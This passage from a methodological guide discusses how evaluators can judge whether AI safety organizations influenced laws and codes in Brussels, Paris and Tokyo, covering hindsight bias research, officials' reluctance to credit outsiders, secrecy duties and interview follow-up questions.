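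A real organization that played no part is a better choice than an invented one, because the evaluator doesn't have to make anything up and officials may already know the name. Larkfield might earn points merely for being familiar, and the evaluator can't measure how many with a placebo nobody has heard of. The groups on the losing side in Louisiana scored about 0.6 points above REACH, but they may have had some influence on the bill, or respondents may simply have heard of them. For the testing clause, the evaluator could choose a think tank of Larkfield's size and reputation that works on AI and copyright.

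She has to check that the organization really did nothing, by asking its staff and looking at published records of meetings and consultation responses. Even then, a staff member may have made a remark over lunch that nobody recorded. She should also ask the organization's permission to list it, since it ought to score badly, and agree not to publish its score.

Finally, the evaluator can tell officials at the start that some organizations on the list may have had no influence. This will probably lower the placebo's score, because officials will feel freer to answer "none", both for the placebo and for Larkfield.

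## Credit lost to hindsight and to reluctance to name outsiders

A placebo organization helps the evaluator spot officials who give too much credit, but not those who give too little, such as an official who says "we would have done that anyway" about a clause her unit would never have written on its own. She may have forgotten how uncertain things were before the law existed, or she may remember and prefer not to credit an outsider.

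### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began psychologists' research on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know. One passage described a campaign that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and broke off before the result. The students assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence stating the outcome. Fischhoff varied this sentence so that it presented each of the four outcomes as true to some students.

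Fischhoff had students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate the chances of possible outcomes. Students who weren't told how it ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance. Those told that the British won gave it 57.2%, although the instructions said to judge from the passage. The estimate for a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21.3% to 38.4%, among students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, including some on a near-riot in Atlanta and on two psychotherapy patients. In all of them, students gave an outcome a higher chance if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

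In a second experiment, he told 80 other students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. A counterfactual interview makes a similar demand, since the official has to set aside the finished law as well as the think tank's paper. When 94 students who knew the ending guessed how others who didn't know it had answered, the gain was still 8.7 points. So an evaluator can't avoid the problem by asking the official what her colleagues expected in March. The evaluator has the same problem, because she will have read the final law before her first interview.

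Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But the wider literature leaves little doubt that the bias exists. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reports a correlation of 0.17, which it describes as small. That is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews found effects of similar size and differ mainly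 in how they describe them.

Both reviews found larger hindsight effects for "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. Hindsight bias may therefore be below the average in an interview about a law, since a law is a real event.

### What hindsight does to an official's answer

Fischhoff also expressed his results as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The Tokyo official gave chances of 40%, 70% and 90% that Japan's AI Safety Institute would have opened by three different dates without a certain seminar. If hindsight had doubled her odds each time, her answers without it would have been about 25%, 54% and 82%, and the seminar's expected contribution would be 11.1 months instead of 7.8.

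The evaluator shouldn't correct the answer like this. The doubling comes from students who had read a short passage, and the prizewinners in Nigeria made the opposite mistake. The calculation is more useful for showing how far off 7.8 months might be. Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more people raised their estimate of its odds once they knew it had happened. If officials are like his students, an organization that won something nobody expected will lose the most credit.

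Hindsight can also work in an organization's favor. Fischhoff asked the students to rate the importance of each detail of the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who believed that the British won gave a rating of 5.78 to the detail that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats, compared with 4.28 among those who didn't know the ending and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas won. An official who knows that the testing clause ended up with fifteen days may likewise find a paper that asked for more days more important than it seemed when it arrived. She may call Larkfield's paper farsighted and still say that the number of days would have gone up without it.

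Hindsight rarely makes people certain, however. Only 2.1% of the students who knew an ending gave it a probability of 100%. An official who says a clause was bound to pass is claiming more certainty than nearly all of them did, and the evaluator should ask what made the outcome certain. There may be a good answer, such as a promise the minister had already made in public.

### Experts who reject a near miss

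Some officials resist the counterfactual because it conflicts with their idea of how politics works. Philip Tetlock, who co-edited the book that proposed six criteria for counterfactuals, tested this on specialists in world politics. In a 1998 article, he found that they tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their theory of the past, but were much more open to them when they helped defend their own failed forecasts. He returned to the subject in 1999, asking, for example, whether the Bolsheviks would have taken power without the First World War. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a blog post on the 1999 article, liberals believed that relatively minor events could have made the Soviet Union much better.

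An official who thinks that laws follow from governments' interests will probably reject the idea that one paper changed a number in a draft, even if it did. One who takes pride in evidence-based policy may accept the idea too easily. To learn which kind of official she is interviewing, the evaluator can ask, well before the counterfactual question, how often someone outside government gets a number in a draft changed.

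Hindsight should have made the chapter on general-purpose AI seem inevitable to Mazzini, but his claim about ChatGPT treats it as an accident, which makes the chapter seem easier to undo. An official who defends the chapter may be just as ready to say that it was coming anyway, so it would be worth asking both the same question. A think tank whose proposed clause was dropped in the last week of negotiations also has reason to remember that the clause nearly survived.

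### Memory of meetings and drafts

Fischhoff describes another study, with Ruth Beyth, that is closer to an official's situation. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to the others. Several events they had thought very unlikely took place, but they hardly remembered being surprised.

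Officials often have to recall events from several years ago. People generally remember the gist of a meeting longer than its date or wording, and they can remember an idea after forgetting who gave it to them. Dür adds that people read what they know now into their memories. An official in Paris may therefore remember that the presidency wanted duties for developers, but not whether she read the Future of Life Institute's paper before or after she first heard the argument for them. If she has to guess, she may name whichever organization has been most visible since.

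ChatGPT has made officials' memories of this less reliable. In May 2022, a French official had to be persuaded, or at least had to think, before agreeing that general-purpose AI needed its own rules. Since ChatGPT came out that November, the point has seemed obvious. If the Institute did help persuade the French, it now looks as if it told them something they already knew.

### Taking the official back to March

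Telling officials about hindsight bias is unlikely to help. *I knew it all along* cites a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even after he had explained it to participants and asked them to avoid it. The evaluator can instead change what the official has in front of her. Fischhoff suggests that people may reason backward from the result, as if solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have gone wrong. The evaluator can lead her through the decision in the order in which it happened:

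| Date | What the evaluator shows | What she asks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The first draft, with five days | What else might the number have been at this point? Who wanted to change it? |
| 24 March | The trade association's letter | If you had bet on the final number that evening, what would you have said? |
| 7 April | Larkfield's paper, with whatever else arrived that week | Would you have changed your bet? |
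| 12 June | The final text | Which other version came closest to being adopted? |

The script for the testing clause gives her the first and last texts together, which is good enough if she has little time. If she has an hour, it's better to hold back the June text. The evaluator should also include proposals that failed, because if every draft she sees leads toward fifteen days, that outcome will look inevitable.

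Asking which version came closest to adoption makes the official describe an alternative in detail. She might remember that the ministry nearly moved the number out of the law and into guidance. But the experts Tetlock studied judged near misses by whether the cases fit their own theories, so the evaluator should ask who proposed that version and when, and look for it in the drafts.

These steps will probably help less than they seem to. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was just as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies, and the official still knows the June text even if the evaluator doesn't show it to her. The main benefit may be that she corrects a date or remembers a draft that the evaluator didn't have.

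An official's answer is free of hindsight only if she gives it before the decision. Suppose an evaluator asks her on 1 April how likely testers are to get at least ten days, and she says 20%. On 14 April, a week after Larkfield's paper came out, she says 35%. Knowledge of the final law can't have caused the rise, but the rise doesn't measure Larkfield's influence either, because other things happened in those two weeks. A year later, the evaluator can also ask her what she said on 1 April. If she remembers saying 40%, the evaluator has a rough idea of how far hindsight has shifted her other answers.

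An evaluator who arrives too late for this can look for anything the official wrote at the time, such as an email in which they told a colleague that five days was "probably final".

### Why officials claim independence

Dür quotes a survey of research on American interest groups by Loomis and Cigler (1995), who say that influence is hard to assess partly because groups claim an impact and decision-makers make "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Groups have funders and members to satisfy. Officials may have several reasons to deny outside influence, and the evaluator needs to consider each because they lead to different kinds of denial.

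One reason officials are reluctant to name outsiders is legitimacy. A minister's decision is easier to defend if his officials heard everyone and then made up their own minds. An official can therefore comfortably say that her unit read two hundred consultation responses, but not that one of them changed the unit's mind. She may freely answer "What did you learn from the responses?" and still refuse to say who persuaded her.

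A drafter may also want the clause to be her own work, especially after a year of arguing for it. If so, she'll be less willing to credit outsiders for a clause that people admire than for one that has caused trouble. An evaluator can check for this by asking about one of each and seeing whether she mentions outsiders only when discussing the troublesome one.

How much officials fear being accused of capture, meaning that their agency serves the interests of those who lobby it, depends on which outsider they credit. The AI Office has faced complaints that it favored American companies, so it has good reason to be careful about crediting any group that those companies fund. Crediting an AI safety organization with one large donor also carries some risk, because an opponent of the law could say that the donor had bought the clause.

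Sometimes an official is protecting a colleague, such as one who showed an unpublished draft to a think tank. The official may admit that the idea came from outside but be vague about how it arrived ("it was in the air by then"). Legal duties of secrecy, which differ between the four capitals, can cause the same vagueness.

Other denials are sincere. If a colleague passed on Larkfield's wording without naming the source, the drafter may truly believe she never used the paper. The evaluator can conclude from her denial only that nobody gave it to her under Larkfield's name.

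Officials may even have nothing to conceal, because an organization can influence them without contacting them. Dür suggests that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies would react to any reform of agricultural policy, so the lobbies may shape a proposal without writing a letter. Few AI safety organizations are as powerful as farmers, but officials who remember the open letter of March 2023 might drop a weak clause to avoid another one, and could truthfully say that no organization had contacted them.

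Officials may also have a narrow idea of what counts as influence. Dür discusses a study of an oil companies' forum that prevented the EU from setting up a compensation fund for pollution damage, as it had wanted. The study still concluded that the forum wasn't particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. An official who says "they just helped with the technical details" may likewise mean that an organization had no influence. But much of what AI safety organizations offer is technical, such as a testing method or a number of days, so the evaluator should ask which details.

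The organizations may also be reluctant to claim credit. According to Dür, groups sometimes play down their influence to avoid provoking others into lobbying against them. A think tank that has persuaded a minister may be happy to let him believe the idea was his, and its own account will then support his denial that it influenced him.

### When a denial is informative

An official's denial is evidence against an organization's claim of influence only if the official would have been less likely to deny the claim had it been true. "We don't take instructions from lobbyists" is not such evidence, because a ministry would say it whether or not the organization had influenced the policy. The same is true of almost any denial by a spokesperson, and of any denial an official makes while a court is reviewing the law.

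A denial is stronger if the official was in a position to know and says where the idea came from. Suppose the drafter says, "I took fifteen days from our cybersecurity rules, and I'd put it in before Easter." The evaluator can check the cybersecurity rules and the date of the draft, so a drafter who was hiding something would be taking a risk by being so specific. Reluctance to name outsiders is also a poor explanation of her denial if she credits others freely, for example by saying that a trade association rewrote half of another article, or if she admires Larkfield and would have liked to credit it.

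Evaluators can also check officials' denials against documents. Suppose an evaluator finds ten clauses in which an unusual phrase from an outside group's consultation response appears word for word in the next draft. She asks the officials whether anybody outside government supplied the wording, without showing them either text. If they say no for four of the ten, she knows that denials in this ministry are often wrong, whether because of reluctance, forgetting or ignorance. But influence through a published consultation response is the easiest kind to admit, so officials may deny private contacts more often than this test suggests.

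### One answer with several explanations

An official may say "We would have done it anyway" because she has forgotten how open the question was, because she doesn't want to credit a think tank, or because the clause really was coming. Her confidence and her reasons don't show which of these is true. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who knew the ending gave more reasons for their judgments than students who didn't, so an official with five good arguments for why the clause was inevitable may have thought of them afterward. Candid officials are also prone to hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham suspect that it comes mainly from how people process information and less from their motives.

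The evaluator can better distinguish reluctance from hindsight by changing the conditions of the interview. If the official gives Larkfield more credit once the recorder is off, she was probably reluctant to do so on the record. If she does so after reading the draft of 3 March, she had probably forgotten something, though she may also have realized that the evaluator already knew. The evaluator can also ask about an input that is safe to credit, such as advice from the OECD or another ministry. If she says the clause would have been the same without that too, she may see the whole clause as inevitable. If she credits only international bodies such as the OECD, as Zenner did, she may be reluctant to name others, unaware of their role, or right about where the ideas came from.

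Comparing an official who has left the ministry with one who still works there may reveal reluctance, since the former official has less to lose. But she has often been away from the file for longer, so her memory may be worse. If she gives Larkfield more credit than her former colleague does, the colleague may be reluctant, or the former official may be thinking of a different paper. The evaluator can ask her what the paper recommended. If she remembers that it asked for thirty days, she is probably thinking of the right one.

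## How openly officials acknowledge influence in Brussels and Paris

Officials' willingness to name outsiders who influenced them may depend partly on where they work. Evaluators can look up the secrecy rules that apply to them, but customs are harder to learn. Lobbyists and researchers often call Brussels open and the French state closed. Most of this evidence comes from practitioners, few of whom have asked officials in both cities about the same decision. Evaluators should treat these claims as hypotheses and check them in their first interviews.

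### Being heard in Brussels

The EU treaties require the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law. Voters don't elect the Commission's staff, so consultation is one of the main ways the staff can show that a proposal is legitimate. In the explanatory memorandum to its AI Act proposal (2021), the Commission counted 1,215 contributions to an earlier consultation, 129 of them from non-governmental organizations. An official can be proud of having heard from any of these organizations, whether or not its reply changed the proposal.

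Public statements give some support to the idea that Brussels freely acknowledges outside advice. In her annual speech to the Parliament in September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published that May. She attributed it to developers, academics and experts and didn't name the Center. This is only one speech by a politician, but officials may likewise acknowledge an idea without naming the organization that promoted it.

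Commission officials don't always hide their own part either. The ai-PULSE conference's speaker page, *Antoine-Alexandre André*, describes the Commission official as the "designer and primary staff drafter" of two AI strategies. Such pages help an evaluator find the person who wrote a text, but that person may now have a reputation as its author to protect. Silicon Continent, a critic, argues that Commission officials win promotion by getting laws passed. If so, sharing the credit for a clause could hurt an official's chances of promotion.

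### Who wrote which words

An EU law has several sets of authors, and each set knows a different part of its history.

| Stage | Who writes | What they can explain | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A small Commission team, after comments from other departments | Where the first draft came from | Why governments later changed it |
| Council | The country holding the presidency, with national delegates | Which government asked for a change | Who persuaded that government at home |
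| Parliament | Lead members, their assistants and the political groups' advisers | Which office tabled an amendment, and sometimes who sent it the wording | What governments would have accepted |
| Three-way negotiations ("trilogues") | Negotiators from all three institutions | What each side gave up in return | Where the other sides' wording came from |

Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table, with the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council in the first three columns and the compromise in the fourth. If the clause's final wording is already in the Council's column, an evaluator should ask people who worked on the Council's text where it came from. If it appears only in the fourth column, she should ask someone who attended the negotiations or prepared the compromise. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the Parliament's refusal to release the fourth column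 of two such tables, so an evaluator has a reasonable chance of obtaining one.

A Council official may correctly say that "the Germans wanted it" without knowing that a think tank had persuaded the ministry in Berlin. To find out, the evaluator has to interview the national official who wrote the delegate's instructions.

### Crediting the process that produced the Code

The AI Office opened work on the Code of Practice in September 2024 with an online meeting for the nearly 1,000 participants, who included companies, academics and civil society groups. One of four working groups covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against them, and companies' internal governance. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, took comments on each, and delivered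 the final Code in July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

An AI Office official therefore has good reasons to credit the process rather than any one organization. She didn't write the Code, so she may not know whose comment changed a sentence. If staff sorted the comments by theme before the chairs read them, even a chair may remember the theme and forget who raised it. Naming one organization out of a thousand would also invite the others to ask why it got special treatment.

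Officials may find some outsiders easier to credit than others. Fortune (2025) published a letter from current and former lawmakers who objected that the third draft presented mandatory tests, such as those for large-scale discrimination, as "entirely voluntary". An official can thank legislators without embarrassment, and she might remember the objection as theirs even if an AI safety organization had raised it first.

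The chairs and vice-chairs are probably the best witnesses. The evaluator can ask the organization for its comments on each draft and note which requests the next draft met. She can then ask the responsible vice-chair whether he had already planned each change and how many others had requested it. But some chairs and vice-chairs had ties to the organizations that now want credit. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the group on technical measures, led the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit on AI policy. An evaluator of KIRA would have to decide whether his drafting counts as KIRA's input or as his own.

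### Discretion and turnover in the Commission

Article 17 of the Staff Regulations, the EU's employment rules for its officials, forbids them to disclose information they received in the line of duty unless it is already public or their institution authorizes them. The duty continues after they leave. Article 11 forbids officials to take instructions from any government, organization or person outside their institution. Contract staff have the same duties. An official who understands "did the think tank influence you?" to mean "did you take instructions?" has a legal reason to say no.

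A strict official may even refuse the last question in the script for the testing clause, which asks for the date and author of a draft or message. The evaluator can then show the official a chronology built from public sources and ask whether anything in it is wrong. The evaluator can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, and the institution normally has fifteen working days to answer. The Commission can still withhold documents to protect its internal deliberations.

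Since January 2025, Commission managers down to heads of unit have had to publish minutes of their meetings with interest groups. An evaluator can check a head of unit's recollections against these minutes. Drafters below that rank can meet a think tank without leaving a public record, so a missing entry is weak evidence that they had no such meeting.

Turnover limits what the present staff can say about the AI Office's early decisions. A recruitment call from the European Commission (2026) for the compliance and safety units offers one-year contracts, extendable to a maximum of six years. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two staff members had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. The Office was also adding 38 people when enforcement began in August, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*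 (2026). Newcomers can explain how the Office uses the Code but know about the Code's origins only from colleagues.

tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, says that the AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the AI Office, ran the unit in the meantime. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026, six months after the chairs had finished the Code. Sioli, or someone who worked under her then, would therefore be a better source than Delescluse for an evaluator asking how the Code came about.

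### The dispute over the safety unit's staff

In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (2026), a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, Luca Bertuzzi claims that many officials in the safety unit have links to effective altruism. He describes that movement as competing with a tradition of AI ethics centered on human rights over which risks the AI Office should put first. He thinks the movement's focus on catastrophes is gaining influence and could affect how the Office regulates companies.

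Members of the movement have encouraged one another to apply. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024) suggested jobs inside the EU institutions, and *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), by effective altruists who work or have worked at the Commission, made the case at greater length. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* and 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* advertised jobs at the Office. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, urged people to apply. But the Opportunities Board's vacancy has the same closing date as the Commission's public call, so the board may only have told more people about a job that anyone could apply for.

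There is also evidence against a takeover by the movement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a Polish member of the Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. He had asked about the Office's capacity, so she was not responding to Bertuzzi, and a cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist. Delescluse is a career official who worked on telecommunications and roaming charges and has no direct experience of AI safety. According to Transformer, early recruits to the unit came from Oxford, RAND, Google and the UK's institute.

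In *EU policy careers*, commenters with experience of the Commission describe low awareness there of effective altruism. They had talked to friends in the Commission about it, and none had changed policy area as a result. As sympathizers, they have little reason to play down the movement's success among themselves. But their account and Bertuzzi's could both be true, because the commenters describe attempts to persuade people across the whole Commission, whereas Bertuzzi writes about one unit, whose staff may have held their views before they arrived.

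An official's link to a movement doesn't establish that an organization influenced policy. Suppose that an official spent two years at the Larkfield Institute before she joined the unit, and then wrote fifteen days into a guideline because she had long thought it right. Larkfield may have taught her this, or it may have hired her because she already believed it. If she got her job through a Larkfield fellowship, an evaluator also has to consider who would otherwise have had it. The manager who saw the shortlist can describe the next candidate, though there may not have been one, since Transformer reports that low pay, slow procedures and the requirement of EU citizenship make the Office's posts hard to fill.

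The dispute probably makes officials more guarded, though that is a guess. CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* described the debate over AI risks as becoming divisive in September 2026, and AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, attributes to effective altruists "a narrow view of human reason". An official with links to effective altruism may avoid crediting an AI safety organization for fear of seeming to confirm the accusation. A colleague who dislikes the movement may attribute every clause about catastrophic risk to it. The evaluator should ask both about a specific dated text. She should also avoid quoting "an official who used to work at an AI safety organization", since that could identify someone in a unit of about 40 people.

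### Contractors and advisers

The Commission also pays outsiders to help assess the risks of general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a €9.08 million tender for this work, in six lots. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), the contracts awarded in late 2025 went to METR (a Berkeley non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI), the research group Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp, among others. They are to build tools for judging the risk that people lose control of a model.

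Officials can credit a contractor openly because they chose it. Contracts also make it easier to study whether another group could have done the same work, since EU award notices normally state how many bids the buyer received. If three groups bid to build the same tool, the evaluator can ask what the second-best bid would have delivered. This is harder when an organization advised officials on what the tender should ask for and then won it. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, tried to influence the Office's staffing in a similar way, by urging the Commission to look outside its own ranks for a lead scientific adviser. An official could have followed their hiring advice without adopting any of their think tank's policies.

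Industry influence is also in dispute. Four civil society organizations complained about the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI, and the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026 (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). The inquiry also covers the Commission's rules on special advisers (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). In reply to earlier criticism, the Commission said Snabe would suspend his roles on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). While the inquiry is open, officials who work with Snabe are likely to be careful about crediting any outsider.

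### Phrases to expect in Brussels

The meanings below are possibilities for the interviewer to test with the follow-up question.

| Phrase | What it may mean | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "We heard all the stakeholders." | The organization took part, as hundreds did | "Which comment made you change the text? What did the text say before?" |
| "It came out of the trilogue." | It was part of a bargain, or she doesn't know which side proposed it | "Which column was it in first?" |
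| "The chairs decided." | She doesn't know, or she doesn't want to choose between participants | "Who drafted that measure? Had the Office asked for it?" |
| "Their input was very useful." | Politeness, or help with something other than this clause | "What did you do with it when it arrived?" |
| "Others were saying the same." | Substitution, overdetermination or reluctance to single anyone out | "Who told you first, and when?" |
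| "I can't discuss internal deliberations." | A legal duty, whatever the true answer is | "Is anything wrong in this chronology of the published texts?" |

### Discretion and reserve in Paris

French officials have two duties that an interviewer can easily confuse. Professional discretion (*discrétion professionnelle*), which is part of the civil service code, covers the facts and documents that public employees come across at work. Only an express decision by their superiors releases them from it, apart from exceptions in law such as the rules on public access to documents. The duty of reserve (*devoir de réserve*) covers how they express opinions, even outside work. It comes from court decisions, and judges expect more restraint from senior officials.

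When a French official is asked what would have happened without an AI safety organization, her answer can combine facts she learned at work with her own judgments. "The first draft had five days" is a fact, and "the minister would have left it at five" is a judgment about her minister. She may invoke the *devoir de réserve* (duty of restraint) to avoid saying either. The evaluator can't infer from this that she is hiding an organization's influence, because the duty applies equally if there was none.

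The French duties aren't clearly stricter on paper than Article 17 of the EU's Staff Regulations. If French officials do say less than officials in Brussels, the reason is more probably how French ministries make decisions or how they regard lobbying.

### Private offices and the corps

French ministers choose personal advisers, the *cabinet*, who work between them and the ministry's permanent departments. A civil servant may know that the *cabinet* changed her department's proposal, but not why. When ministries disagree, the prime minister's office decides, and officials record the decision in a document called a *bleu*. The public usually can't see it for 25 years, but an official may be willing to say whether one exists.

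French ministers' advisers leave when their minister does. Four people became prime minister in 2024 and 2025, so the advisers who worked on INESIA, the evaluation institute the government created in January 2025, have probably moved on and may be easier to interview than people still in post. The prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security and the economy ministry's department for enterprise steer INESIA. The secretariat handles defense secrets every day, so the enterprise department is probably the better place to start.

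Many senior officials also belong to a *corps*, a professional body that they join after attending one of a few selective schools and that shapes their whole career. Members work in ministries, private offices and companies, and often know one another. An official who hears an idea from a fellow member may plausibly regard it as a colleague's advice, even if that colleague now works for a company or a think tank. The shared careers are well documented, but evidence that officials forget or conceal such conversations is harder to find. The evaluator can ask "who did you talk to about this outside the ministry?", which doesn't require the official to call anyone a lobbyist.

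### The standing of lobbying

Writers on French politics often trace suspicion of lobbying to the Revolution. The Le Chapelier law of 1791 banned associations of workers and employers on the principle that no special interest should stand between citizens and the general interest. This history may explain why a French official would dislike the word "lobbying", but it's weak evidence about what she will admit in 2026. The government has been open about some outside advice on AI. In September 2023 it set up a committee on generative AI with members from companies and universities, named them, and published their 25 recommendations in March 2024. An official may readily credit such a committee with an idea, and the evaluator then has to find out who gave it to the members.

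France's transparency authority, the HATVP, has kept a register of lobbyists since 2017. Registered organizations report once a year which subjects they lobbied on and what kinds of officials they approached. They don't have to name the official or give the date of a meeting. Contacts that the official initiated don't count, so Larkfield wouldn't have to report a seminar that a ministry invited it to. The register can therefore confirm that an organization lobbied on AI, but unlike the Commission's published minutes, it seldom helps to check an official's memory of a particular conversation.

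### Cédric O and Mistral

The HATVP also reviews the private jobs that former ministers take within three years of leaving government. Those rules drew attention in late 2023 because of Cédric O, who was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He then became an adviser to Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, and held shares in it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead.

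Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says that O ran Mistral's EU relations, that President Macron listened to him, and that he played a key role in pushing the government to oppose regulating these models. He also helped start an open letter against the Act that 150 European companies signed. The article is a critic's account, and its claim about O, like an AI safety organization's claim of success, should be tested by asking whether policy would have differed without him. The French position might have been similar, because Macron had industrial reasons of his own to protect a French company, and Germany and Italy took the same position. Someone who worked in the president's or the prime minister's office that autumn could say whether the position was already settled before Mistral made its case.

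The controversy could make officials more or less candid. An official may deny all outside influence because the phrase reminds people of Mistral, or she may gladly credit a non-profit to show that the government listened to someone other than industry. The French presidency's text of May 2022, which dates from O's last weeks in government, included duties for developers of general-purpose AI, but France opposed binding rules eighteen months later. An official who wants the French position to look consistent may therefore play down the earlier text and anyone who influenced it. The evaluator can ask separately what the company and the non-profit each changed, and compare how readily the official answers each question.

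### Interviewing French elites

French researchers have written a good deal about interviewing people more powerful than themselves, mostly by reflecting on their own fieldwork, so this evidence is also practitioners' testimony. In *S'imposer aux imposants* ("Imposing oneself on the imposing"), Chamboredon, Pavis, Surdez and Willemez (1994) describe the difficulties they had as novice sociologists when interviewees of higher social standing took control of the conversation. The standard advice to put interviewees at ease is of little use with a director in a French ministry, who is already at ease. The evaluator's problem is to get her own questions answered.

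*L'art d'interviewer les dirigeants* (1999), a collection on interviewing leaders edited by the political scientist Samy Cohen, stresses preparation and critical distance from what leaders say. An evaluator in Paris therefore needs to know the dates of the texts and the names of the offices well enough to notice when an official skips a step. Leuffen's good experience with access in Paris is encouraging, but an official who agrees to a meeting may still spend it repeating the ministry's public position.

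Officials may explain to a young evaluator how a decision moves between a department, the *cabinet* and the prime minister's office, which they would assume an experienced researcher knew. Her junior status becomes a drawback at the counterfactual question, when she has to interrupt a polished account to ask about a specific number or month.

The wording of the question may also matter. The French verb *influencer* can sound like an accusation, whereas *éclairer* (to inform or enlighten) suggests that the state kept control of its decision. An interviewer can start with *éclairer* but should ask the counterfactual question in plain terms. Otherwise, an official may agree that a paper "enlightened" her department without saying whether it changed anything.

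### Phrases to expect in Paris

| Phrase | What it may mean | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| *"On les a reçus."* ("We met them.") | A meeting took place, perhaps out of politeness | "What did your note on the meeting recommend?" |
| *"Ça a nourri notre réflexion."* ("It fed into our thinking.") | Real influence that she prefers to describe modestly, or courtesy | "Which option did you add or drop afterward?" |
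| *"C'est un arbitrage."* ("It was settled higher up.") | She doesn't know the reason, or doesn't want to give it | "What did your department propose before that? Is there a *bleu*?" |
| *"C'était dans l'air du temps."* ("Everyone was thinking it.") | Substitution, hindsight, or a conversation with a colleague from the same *corps* | "Who put it in writing first in your ministry?" |
| *"La France a toujours défendu cette position."* ("France has always held this position.") | The official line, which may hide a change | "How does that fit with the text of May 2022?" |
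| *"Je suis tenue au devoir de réserve."* ("I'm bound by the duty of reserve.") | She can't give an opinion, or wants to end the subject | "Without giving an opinion, could you tell me which published text I should read next?" |

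## How openly officials acknowledge influence in Tokyo and Seoul

Much of what officials in Tokyo and Seoul tell visitors could come from rules that an evaluator can look up, such as a transfer every two years or a prison term for leaking secrets. These rules are a better starting point than national character, which visitors often use as the explanation. Curtis, who compares politicians and bureaucrats in Japan with those elsewhere, thinks both Japanese and foreign observers overrate how unusual the country is. He points out that "iron triangle", a term many Japanese use for the ties between their bureaucrats, industry and ruling party, was coined in the United States.

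### Private views and public positions in Tokyo

In Japanese, *tatemae* is the position someone presents in public, and *honne* is their private view. Foreign researchers often hear that an official will give them the *tatemae* first and the *honne* only once she trusts them.

The evidence on how openly officials acknowledge influence comes mostly from researchers' own experience. *Japan Studies at a Distance* (Hartley 2017) draws on years of interviewing Japanese officials and businesspeople in Southeast Asia. Hartley compared a blandly worded Japanese aid strategy for Thailand with what an aid official in Bangkok told him about it. He found that the published wording covered fairly concrete goals, which other countries might have objected to. But this is one researcher's account, and he thinks Japanese professionals abroad reflect on their work more openly than colleagues at home. A French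 or Commission official might also explain a vague strategy more plainly in private.

An evaluator shouldn't assume that what an official says in private is more accurate than what she says in public. If she says over a drink that an expert panel only approved what her ministry had already decided, she may be describing how the law came about, or she may be annoyed that the panel ignored her. Pempel (2012), in *Japanese Bureaucratic Transparency*, describes ministries that gave reporters food, drink and "off the record" background material, and reporters who were reluctant to print anything unflattering. As a result, newspapers often carried what officials wanted the public to hear.

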